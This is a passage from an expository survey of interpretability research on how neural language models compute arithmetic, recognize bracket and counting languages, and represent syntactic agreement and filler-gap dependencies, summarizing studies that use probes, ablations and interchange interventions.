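*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion by examining individual neurons. It studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", without further training the models on arithmetic.

Activation patching on Llama-3 8B showed that a few attention heads bring information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

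Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can describe. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number in the question falls within some range, or when it leaves a particular remainder after division. No single rule picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each rule that applies raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

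They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind, and tested the classification by ablation. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions. Removing the neurons whose rules matched a particular question lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. Results were similar for versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, starting with the earliest one that could add well, so there is no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier algorithm.

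Nikankin and colleagues also used this account to study the network's mistakes. They first suspected that the network fails when too few rules apply, but its wrong answers had more matching neurons than its right ones. In total, though, these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less when the network was wrong.

A label such as "active for answers between 150 and 180" leaves part of the computation unexplained, because the neuron needs some information about the answer's size before it can respond. The researchers also chose the types of rule from patterns they could recognize, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the network. They limit their conclusion to models that read several digits as one token.

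Heuristics may also explain how language models compare quantities. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The hand-written algorithm converts both to the same unit and compares them. If a model did this, the exact difference between the two quantities (on a logarithmic scale) should predict how strongly it prefers one answer.

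For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact difference explained 69% of the variation in the model's preference, while two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. When the quantities were nearly equal, the figures were 2% and 76%. The models make most of their mistakes when the two cues conflict, as in the example, where 110 cm has the larger number and 1.2 m has the larger unit. Changing the parts of the internal state aligned with each cue shifted the answers in the expected direction. So the model seems, at least in part, to keep the numbers and units separate and weigh them against each other instead of converting them first.

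### Which accounts can be true together

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe the network at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 counts as a heuristic, but we would also expect to find such a neuron if the network reads its answer from a circle of 10. Goodfire could sort the neurons in Llama's addition module by the circle they read from and write to.

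The two accounts disagree about whether the network has computed the sum before these neurons act. In the helical account, earlier layers compute a + b and later neurons read it out, whereas in the heuristic account the answer may emerge only when all the small contributions are added. One could test this by replacing the helix for a + b with the helix for another number and checking whether the neurons that respond to ranges and remainders all switch to the new sum.

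In a third account of addition, the network works out the answer's rough size and exact last digit separately. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) propose this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For 17 + 25, the network would estimate that the answer is somewhere from 38 to 47 and work out that it ends in 2, which leaves only 42. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, considers their evidence suggestive but not definitive.

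This account fits well with the helix. The line and the circle of 100 give the approximate size, and the smaller circles give the last digit. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes almost the same division, in which slowly varying features give the size of the answer and rapidly varying ones give facts such as whether it is even. However, it attributes the rapidly varying features mainly to attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the addition to MLPs. The results may differ because the models do, since the earlier work mainly studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic.

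The school procedure is the hardest to combine with the others, because none of them passes a carry from the units to the tens. A probe might still detect a carry in a network that never computes one. Two digits produce a carry exactly when the last digit of their sum is smaller than both of them. For example, 7 + 5 = 12, and 2 is smaller than both 7 and 5. A network that represents the units digits and the last digit of the answer therefore has all the information needed to work out the carry.

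### Carries between tokens

A network can avoid carries more easily when each number is a single token. Llama splits a four-digit number into at least two tokens, and the sum of the lower parts may then overflow into the higher part. Some kind of carry seems hard to avoid in that case, although it would pass between groups of digits instead of single columns. The studies of Llama above used only numbers short enough to avoid this.

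Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums in Qwen3-4B, which had to add three ten-digit numbers and write the answer digit by digit. They propose that the model first estimates a continuous "carry potential" and then rounds it down to a whole number. For a given column, the potential is:

Φ = r1/10 + r2/100 + r3/1000 + …

Here r1 is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r2 the sum two columns to the right, and so on, all without carries. In 555 + 448, the hundreds column has a potential of 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, so it receives a carry of 1. In 555 + 444, the potential would be 0.99 and the carry 0. A small error in estimating the potential is enough to give the wrong carry, which would explain why a cascade is hard for the model and why its mistakes are often off by exactly 1.

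The model's errors clustered near whole-number values of the potential, as this theory predicts. In a two-dimensional map of its final-layer states, sums with the same column total lay along a path ordered by potential, with the mistakes mostly in the gaps between digits. But this evidence comes from probes and the geometry of the states, so it doesn't show that the model computes the potential and then rounds it. Swapping the potential between two sums would test this directly. If the potential lies along a fixed direction, the test that Mueller and colleagues used should detect it too, because copying the potential also copies the carry.

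Many current models can also write out their working, and then the carry appears in the text. Dalton tested whether a matching variable exists inside the model, using Olmo-3 7B, an open model with public versions from several stages of training. One version had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. The final version had also been through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

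At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the carries with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common value. Moving the internal state along the direction the probe found didn't make the answer with the other carry more likely.

Dalton then used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. Dalton chose pairs of four-digit sums that differed in the carry into one column, so that changing this carry should alter only one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the fine-tuned version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final version. The learned component took up about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions, so these failures don't come from searching too small a space. Copying the entire state at eight tokens, just before the model worked on the column, never gave the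 full predicted answer.

The written working may be part of the reason. By the time the model reaches the hundreds column, it has often written something like "carry the 1" for the tens. A swap inside the network doesn't change those words, so the model can still get the original carry from them.

Dalton's experiments on the text fit this explanation. Preventing the final model from attending to the step where it used a carry did about as much damage as blocking a random step. When Dalton also blocked the previous step, where the model had usually worked out the carry, the digit in that column changed clearly more often than after blocking two random steps. Other digits also changed, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so the damage wasn't limited to the carry. But the model appears to depend on the carry in its written working, even though none of the interventions could isolate a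 carry in its internal state.

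## Automata as hypotheses for bracket and counting tasks

There are many ways to add two numbers, so researchers who looked for a carry in a language model had to guess which intermediate quantities it might use. Theory narrows the options when the task is to recognize a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets. Computer scientists know what kind of memory a machine needs to recognize the main types of formal language, and a researcher can use the contents of that memory as the variables of a high-level model.

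### States, counters and stacks

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in one of its accepting states. Two states are enough to check whether a string has an even number of a's. Every language that a finite automaton can recognize has a single smallest automaton, which provides a standard hypothesis about how a network recognizes that language.

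A counter is a whole number that a machine can raise, lower or compare with zero. A machine needs one to recognize aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by equally many b's, because a finite set of states can't keep track of every possible n. A stack is a list that a machine can change only at the top, by pushing an item on or popping one off.

The Dyck language with k bracket types contains all correctly nested strings of those brackets. To recognize it with a stack, we push every opening bracket, and at every closing bracket we pop the top item and check that the two match. The depth is the number of brackets still open. For the string ({}), the trace is:

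| Symbol | Stack afterwards | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 |
| { | ( { | 2 |
| } | ( | 1 |
| ) | empty | 0 |

The incorrect string ({)} has the same depths as the correct string ({}), which are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so a depth counter accepts it. The stack rejects it at the third symbol, because the top item is a curly bracket. Giving each bracket type its own counter doesn't help, since each type balances by itself. A counter is enough for one type of bracket, but two or more types require a stack.

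Researchers often limit the nesting depth to a maximum m, partly because people rarely nest clauses more than three deep. The number of possible stacks is then finite, so a finite automaton can recognize the language by having one state for each. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, there are 15 possible stacks. The automaton and the stack give the same answers and differ only in how they store the stack's contents. The automaton uses one variable with 15 values, while the stack divides the same information into three slots.

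Much of the work on these languages proves that a certain kind of network can implement a certain machine. Such a proof shows that a hypothesis is possible, but training may still produce a network that works differently.

### Counters in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each, much as an automaton does. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, updates each number c in its memory like this:

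new c = f × c + i × g

The network uses the current symbol and its previous state to compute f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, and g, which lies between −1 and 1. If f and i are both 1 and g is +1 or −1, then c is a counter. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) contrasts this with the GRU, a similar design in which the new value is a weighted average of the old one and a proposed one. The GRU's values stay between −1 and 1, so it can't count without limit unless its numbers have infinite precision.

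They then trained a small LSTM and a small GRU, with 10 memory values each, on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM worked up to n = 256. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one extra b once n passed 38. On test strings with nearly matching numbers of a's and b's, the LSTM got 100% right and the GRU 87%. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which takes two counters, the LSTM got 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

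Plots of the LSTM's memory show values that climb steadily through the a's and fall through the b's. The LSTM's errors also look like those of a slightly inaccurate counter. Beyond n = 256, it rejected aⁿbⁿ and for a while accepted strings with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, which needs 99 b's to return to zero after 98 a's. They didn't test whether changing a counting value during a run changed the network's answer, but the pattern of errors is good evidence that the network counts.

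### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Researchers can try to derive a machine from the network instead of proposing one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, do this with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a string on which it fails.

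This is harder to answer because the network can process infinitely many strings. The researchers divide the network's internal states into a few groups, which gives a second, rough automaton, and compare it with the proposed one. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they give L* the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they divide the groups more finely and continue.

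The method recovered the right automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. It also recovered the target language in 36 of 54 experiments on random languages.

For balanced parentheses, the networks had learned strings of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, until it reached 8. Random search for counterexamples reached only depth 2 or 3. Since the method always produces a finite automaton, it would represent a network that counts as a series of ever larger automata, none of which would identify the counter.

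The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had perfect scores on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples but accepted "25.net". Researchers who assumed that these networks had learned the intended languages would have tested the wrong high-level model.

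*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) found the same problem in transformers, which can score perfectly on whole sequences despite having learned the wrong language. Extraction reveals less about a transformer's internals, though. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) explains that a transformer processes all the symbols at once, so its state transitions are only a "simulation". Transformers can also take parallel shortcuts that skip most of an automaton's intermediate states. Even for recurrent networks, the final automaton describes only the network's answers, so two networks that reach the same answers in different ways should produce the same automaton.

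### How much memory a bounded stack needs

With k bracket types and a maximum depth of m, there are kᵐ different full stacks, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A network must therefore be able to distinguish them all. If it has d memory values of p bits each, it has at most 2^(dp) possible states, so:

d ≥ m log₂(k) / p

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues prove this bound in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) and show that recurrent networks can come within a constant factor of it. Their LSTM construction divides the memory into m slots. It pushes a bracket by writing to the first free slot and pops one by erasing the last slot in use. Only the top item passes to the output. This takes 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m memory values, or 150 for k = 100,000 bracket types and a depth of m = 3. A construction with a separate unit for each state of a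 finite automaton would need about 10²⁰ units.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly this size, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 or 5. After 20 million training symbols, the networks closed brackets with an error below 0.0001, even in strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 types and a depth of 5, there are about 34 billion full stacks, so the networks can have seen only a tiny fraction of them and can't have learned each one as an unrelated state. This is evidence against the flat automaton and for some more compact division into parts. But the researchers didn't look for slots in the networks' memory, so the networks may divide the information in another way.

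### Stacks in transformers

A transformer can find the top of a stack without ever pushing or popping anything. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, prove this with a two-layer construction:

1. At each position, the first layer attends equally to all the symbols so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The average is the depth divided by the position, and the layer converts this into a vector that represents the depth alone.
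2. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth as the current position. This is always the top of the stack.

For example, the depths after each symbol in `({}` are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round too.

Yao and colleagues also give a different construction, in which each layer matches the innermost remaining brackets and cancels them. For a maximum depth of D, it needs D + 1 layers and never computes the depth. Both constructions are correct, so the theory that supplied the stack doesn't determine which variables a transformer should have. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned 16 such languages with over 99.9% accuracy on strings of the lengths seen in training and over 94% on longer ones, provided the input gave each position as a single number. These results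 show that training can succeed, but not that it produces either construction.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had already looked inside trained networks. They compared two-layer transformers with and without an extra symbol at the start of each string. They called a network's attention compatible with a stack if, after each closing bracket, some head attended most to the last bracket still open. (They left out closing brackets that end a balanced stretch.)

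The network with the extra symbol had perfect compatibility on strings as long as those in training, and on longer strings its compatibility correlated closely with its accuracy. The researchers concluded that the network's computations resemble those of a stack automaton. But the network without the extra symbol had almost no compatibility on two bracket types, even at training lengths of 40 to 50 symbols, where its accuracy was close to perfect. At lengths of 76 to 100, its accuracy was 14.5%, compared with 93.3% for the other network. The stack-like pattern was associated with generalizing to longer strings, but a network could do the task at familiar lengths without it.

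### Many attention patterns solve the same task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that the task and the attention pattern are only weakly linked. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket, and ask what the second layer must do to be correct on strings of any length.

Suppose a string contains one open bracket, and we insert the same matched pair after it a thousand times. The right closing bracket at the end is still the same. If the two brackets of the inserted pair don't cancel in the second layer, their contributions pile up and drown out the one bracket that matters. The researchers turn this requirement into a condition on the attention scores. For every matched pair and every closing bracket q that attends to it:

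score(q, opening bracket) − score(q, closing bracket) = a constant that doesn't depend on q

Under mild assumptions, every perfect network of this kind meets this balance condition, and a perfect network is possible whenever the condition holds, the first layer is suitable and the MLP is large enough. The condition barely constrains the attention pattern. Uniform attention, in which each position attends equally to everything before it, meets the condition because all the scores are the same. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length, and the uniform-attention transformers they trained were over 99% accurate.

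If matched brackets cancel, the average reduces to a sum of the vectors for the brackets still open. That sum contains the entire stack, and the MLP can extract the type of the deepest bracket from it. The network would then have a variable for the top of the stack, even though its attention pattern doesn't resemble a stack. The lack of a stack-like attention pattern is therefore not evidence against the stack as a high-level model, as long as the model doesn't specify how the network finds the top item.

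Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training still favours stack-like attention by training two-layer, one-head transformers on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most had no clear stack-like attention pattern. They then compared networks trained from 40 different sets of starting weights by adding up the squared differences between their attention patterns on one string. The average difference was 2.20, or 2.27 for networks without information about position, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on the network's design.

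The networks also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Training them with a penalty for violating the balance condition improved their performance on these strings. The condition predicted behaviour that the networks' attention patterns didn't, because it concerns how a matched pair affects the whole computation.

Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time. They prove that the same weight matrix can occur in two transformers that compute different functions. Their results don't count against interventions that test a variable's effect on the output.

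### Testing depth and the top of the stack

Such tests suggest that some networks rely on stack-like attention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer, one-head transformers, but with at least 20 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 or more. In their main networks, the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack.

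On the harder languages, they blocked this one attention connection, and accuracy on brackets at least 10 positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. They also ran the network on corrupted strings and restored parts of its normal state. Restoring the state before the second layer's attention step had no effect, but restoring it afterwards recovered the right answer every time.

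Probes could also read the depth from the networks' internal states. Removing the directions that the probes used had almost no effect, but interventions on the attention step's inputs showed that the networks do use depth to help direct the attention. This fits the construction by Yao and colleagues, in which the network uses depth to find the right bracket and then no longer needs it to choose the type of closing bracket. The effect of removing depth therefore depends on where in the network we remove it.

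It is unclear why these networks learned stack-like attention when most of those trained by Wen and colleagues didn't. These networks were trained on languages with many more bracket types and greater depths, and either difference could matter.

The evidence from transformers is more limited for counters. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) used probes to recover the depth from small transformers trained on languages that need only counters. As a check, the researchers compiled a hand-written program for one bracket type into a transformer's weights and confirmed that their probes could find the depth there.

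Singh (2026) followed this up with an ablation in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. The one-layer networks learned strings that interleave several types of bracket, each of which has to balance by itself, so ({)} is allowed. Singh trained a probe to read the depth for one bracket type and removed the probe's main direction from the network's final state. The share of strings with every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

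This shows that the output depends on the direction, but the output requires only whether the depth is above zero, because an opening bracket is always allowed and a closing bracket is allowed at any depth above zero. A direction that only separated zero from all other depths would be just as necessary. Singh also applied the ablation after the transformer had finished its computation, so the result doesn't show how the network gets the depth. An interchange intervention earlier in the network could distinguish a counter from a yes-or-no signal. If we replaced a depth of 1 with a depth of 3, a network with a counter should allow two more closing brackets later in the string.

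All of these transformers learned only brackets or similar artificial tasks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses bounded Dyck strings to study Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model. It compares the components that matter under intervention with those whose weights are most tightly constrained.

### Redwood's bracket classifier

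The AI safety organization Redwood Research tested a much more detailed hypothesis about a single network. The network, a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings.

With one type of bracket, a string is balanced exactly when it has equally many opening and closing brackets and its depth never falls below zero. The string `())(` meets the first condition but fails the second, because its depth is −1 after the third symbol.

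The researchers adapted these checks to what they had already found by studying the network, which seems to work from right to left and use proportions instead of a running count. They hypothesized that head 0.0 (the first head in the first layer) computes the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. For a balanced string, this proportion is exactly one half at the first bracket and at most one half everywhere else. In `)(`, the proportion at the last bracket is 1, so the string fails. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count check, and head 2.1 combines the results of the never-below-zero check from all positions.

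To test such hypotheses, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a method based on swaps that shouldn't matter. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a test string and note whether it is balanced.
2. For each component in the hypothesis, choose another random string with the same result on the check that the component supposedly performs, and use the component's output on that string.
3. For every component that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use its output on a random string.
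4. Let the network finish, and measure its loss on the test string.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. The researchers put the loss on a scale from 0%, for randomly shuffled answers, to 100%, for the intact network:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check the counts and one checks the depth | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
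| The same, with the count heads relying on head 0.0 | 88% |
| The depth check happens separately at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of head 0.0's attention | 84% |
| Full account of both checks | 72% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% shows how the method can help refine a hypothesis. The first hypothesis looked good by itself because strings that pass one version of the check usually pass the other too. The researchers already suspected from their earlier study of the network that it made the extra check, but they couldn't have told from the first score alone that the hypothesis was missing it.

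The percentages are easy to overrate. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would score about 87%, which is better than the full account does. The researchers acknowledge the problem but still consider the result meaningful, because the network is so confident that each wrong answer after a swap adds a lot to the loss. The evidence for individual steps can also be thin. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string, the score dropped only from 88% to 84%.

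In one case, the score rose for the wrong reason. The researchers made the position-by-position hypothesis more specific by naming the components that supply the information at each position. The score rose from 77% to 84%, even though a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. The added detail allowed them to take those components' outputs from different strings, and mixing the strings obscured signals of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed.

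## Linguistic theory as a hypothesis about syntax in language models

English has no official definition like that of a formal language. But linguists have spent decades working out which properties of a sentence determine its form, and researchers can use these properties as variables in a high-level model. Four of them come up often in work on language models:

- Number: whether a noun or verb is singular or plural.
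- Grammatical subject: the noun phrase that a verb agrees with.
- Clause boundary: where a clause inside a larger sentence begins and ends.
- Gap: the empty place that a moved phrase leaves behind. In "I know what she built", we interpret "what" as the object of "built", where a word like "it" would normally stand.

### Two rules for choosing a verb

In "The keys next to the counter are", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". The singular noun "counter" is a distractor. Two simple high-level models of how a network might choose between "is" and "are" have the same intermediate variable, N:

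- Structural subject: find the subject of the verb and set N to its number.
- Nearest noun: find the last noun before the verb and set N to its number.

In both models, the output is "are" if N is plural and "is" if N is singular. For the base input "The keys next to the counters", both give "are". They disagree when we replace N with its value on a counterfactual input whose two nouns differ in number:

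| Counterfactual input | Output, structural subject | Output, nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key next to the counters | is | are |
| The keys next to the counter | are | is |

The counterfactual "The key next to the counter" would be useless here, because both models then predict "is".

A third rule, which makes the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, gives the same answers as the structural rule on all these inputs. A sentence beginning "The friend the lawyers like" separates the two, because "like" agrees with the second noun, "lawyers". The nearest-noun rule also gets this verb right, so neither type of sentence rules out both shortcuts.

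### Both rules in one network

Some of the first detailed evidence came from an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb form. Two units stood out:

| Beginning of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
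|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. Neither matters much in a sentence like "The boy greets the guy", where no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

The network also has at least 10 units that follow the nearest-noun rule. They register the number of "boy" and then switch when "cars" arrives. Removing all 10 hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of the same size did. So the network contains something like both of the high-level models. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the nearest-noun units may cause such errors, but didn't test this.

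The two long-range number units must keep their values when the network reads "cars". In the LSTM's update, f × c + i × g, the old value c survives if f is near 1 and i is near 0. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and its connections to both number units push f up and i down. It seems to signal that the subject's number should be kept until the main verb. But the evidence comes mostly from activity and connection weights. Removing the number units reduced accuracy to chance, while removing unit 1150 alone did not. Removing a group of syntax-related units did harm agreement across a distractor, so other units may supply the same signal.

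### Agreement in transformers

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) ran interchange interventions on single neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers. They tested 300 sentence beginnings for each of six sentence structures. They replaced each neuron's value with its value on the same beginning with the subject's number changed, and measured how far this shifted the balance between the singular and plural verb forms.

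In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers. When anything came between the subject and verb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. XLNet had one pattern for all structures, possibly because its training covers many different word orders.

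This split doesn't correspond to the two rules. A single adverb, as in "The kids gently admire", was enough to produce the second pattern, although "kids" is both the subject and the nearest noun. The transformer's design may explain the split. When the subject comes right before the verb, the network predicts the verb from the subject's position, where the number is already available. After an adverb, attention has to bring the number from an earlier position. Neither high-level model includes this step, because neither specifies where the network keeps the information.

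Finlayson and colleagues also found that similar structures tend to share important neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the overlap in layer 21 of 24 resembled their estimate of the structures' similarity, but they picked that layer because it matched the estimate best.

### Moving a verb into the wrong clause

A network that follows the structural rule has to tell clauses apart to find the verb's subject. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the main verb "is" falls outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses this clause boundary.

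They first trained linear classifiers to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one, which gave them eight directions in BERT's internal state. They then replaced the main verb with a blank for BERT to fill in. By reversing the state at the blank along some of these directions, they made the state look as if the blank were inside the relative clause. If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb's subject, it should now tend to predict a verb that agrees with "officers".

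The probability of the wrong verb form, normally about 8%, rose by up to 14 percentage points. Moving the blank further "outside" the clause generally lowered it by at most 2 points, but by up to 16 points in sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong form a higher probability than the right one. As the theory predicts, the probability changed little when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Random directions didn't produce this pattern.

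The intervention worked only in layers 5 to 8 of 12, although probes could detect the boundary in every layer. Even in layers 5 to 8, BERT usually still chose the right verb, so these directions are at most part of what determines the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues multiplied the altered component by four, which may have produced states that never occur when BERT runs normally.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on four other types, though less strongly. A single variable for "inside a relative clause" would explain why the directions transferred, but not why they worked less strongly.

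### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several methods for finding such variables on 29 English tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One pair in the agreement task is "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "is" and "are" respectively. Both are grammatical, and they differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

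Each method supplies one direction, a, in the network's state at a given layer and word. If b is the state on the base input and s the state on the counterfactual, the intervention changes b only along that direction:

new state = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The score is how far this moves the logit difference from the base answer towards the counterfactual one. For the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS averaged 10.74, probes 3.66 and random directions 0.03.

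But DAS can also create effects that have nothing to do with grammar. When Arora and colleagues replaced the right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", DAS still found directions that produced them. After they subtracted these control scores, DAS scored lower than the probes (3.34 against 4.24). DAS even found an effect in an untrained network. Without such a control, a high score is therefore weak evidence for a grammatical variable.

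They also followed two tasks through training. The first concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a suitable context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but not if "The" replaces "No". Early in training, the effect appeared mainly near the end of the sentence, as if the network moved the information there directly from the first word. An intermediate stop had appeared at "has" by step 2,000 of 143,000, and another at "that" by step 3,000. The second task, which involves gaps, took longer, and its last intermediate stop appeared after step 10,000.

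Arora and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms develop in discrete stages. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied gaps in the same model and found that the effects grew steadily with training, and faster for common constructions than for rare ones. Both results can be right because a new stop can appear suddenly while the overall effect grows gradually. Both studies compare only a handful of saved versions of the model, which makes it hard to tell a jump from a quick rise.

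### Testing whether constructions share a mechanism

Many syntacticians hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions are versions of one thing, a filler-gap dependency. Each has a displaced phrase (the filler) and a gap where we interpret it. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this idea on Pythia models with seven constructions, counting questions after "know" and after "wonder" separately. The slash in these examples marks where the network has to predict the next word:

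| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count in 16,622 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked / was | The boy and the man liked / him | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked / . | I know that the man liked / him | 308 |
| Main question | Who did the man like / ? | Did the man like / him | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked / . | It was clear that the man liked / the boy | 20 |
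| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked / was | That the man liked / it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked / . | Actually, the man liked / the boy | 6 |

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, write the hypothesis as a causal model with one binary variable, FILLER_PRESENT. If it is 1, the network should predict a gap, and if it is 0, an object. A network with a separate variable for each construction would give the same answers on every sentence, but transferring an intervention can help to distinguish the two possibilities:

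1. Use DAS to learn a direction from embedded questions with and without a filler.
2. Keep this direction fixed and move to clefts.
3. Copy the value along it from a sentence with a filler into "It was clear that the man liked".
4. Check whether a full stop has become more likely compared with "the boy".

If clefts had their own variable along an unrelated direction, the swap should do little.

Boguraev and colleagues found clear transfer to constructions left out of training. They compared this with transfer to two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The second was a choice between a full stop and an object after different kinds of verb, which should reveal whether a direction merely makes a full stop more likely. In single-clause sentences, transfer to other filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either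 control at every position.

The single-mechanism theory doesn't predict all the details, however. Transfer was weaker when one set of sentences involved people ("who") and the other involved things ("what"). At the final verb in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, this difference had a large effect, while whether the construction had been in the training set had no significant effect. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the learned direction partly encodes the expected object, since this usually changes from "him" to "it" when "who" changes to "what".

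Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones tended to provide slightly more. Two exceptions were relative clauses, which were the most common construction but a poor source, and topicalization, which was rare but a poor recipient. Boguraev and colleagues say these exceptions arise because the two constructions share few features with the others. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few constructions.

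Directions from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They stopped working at "said" and recovered only towards "liked". A network that stored FILLER_PRESENT until it reached the gap should not show this drop.

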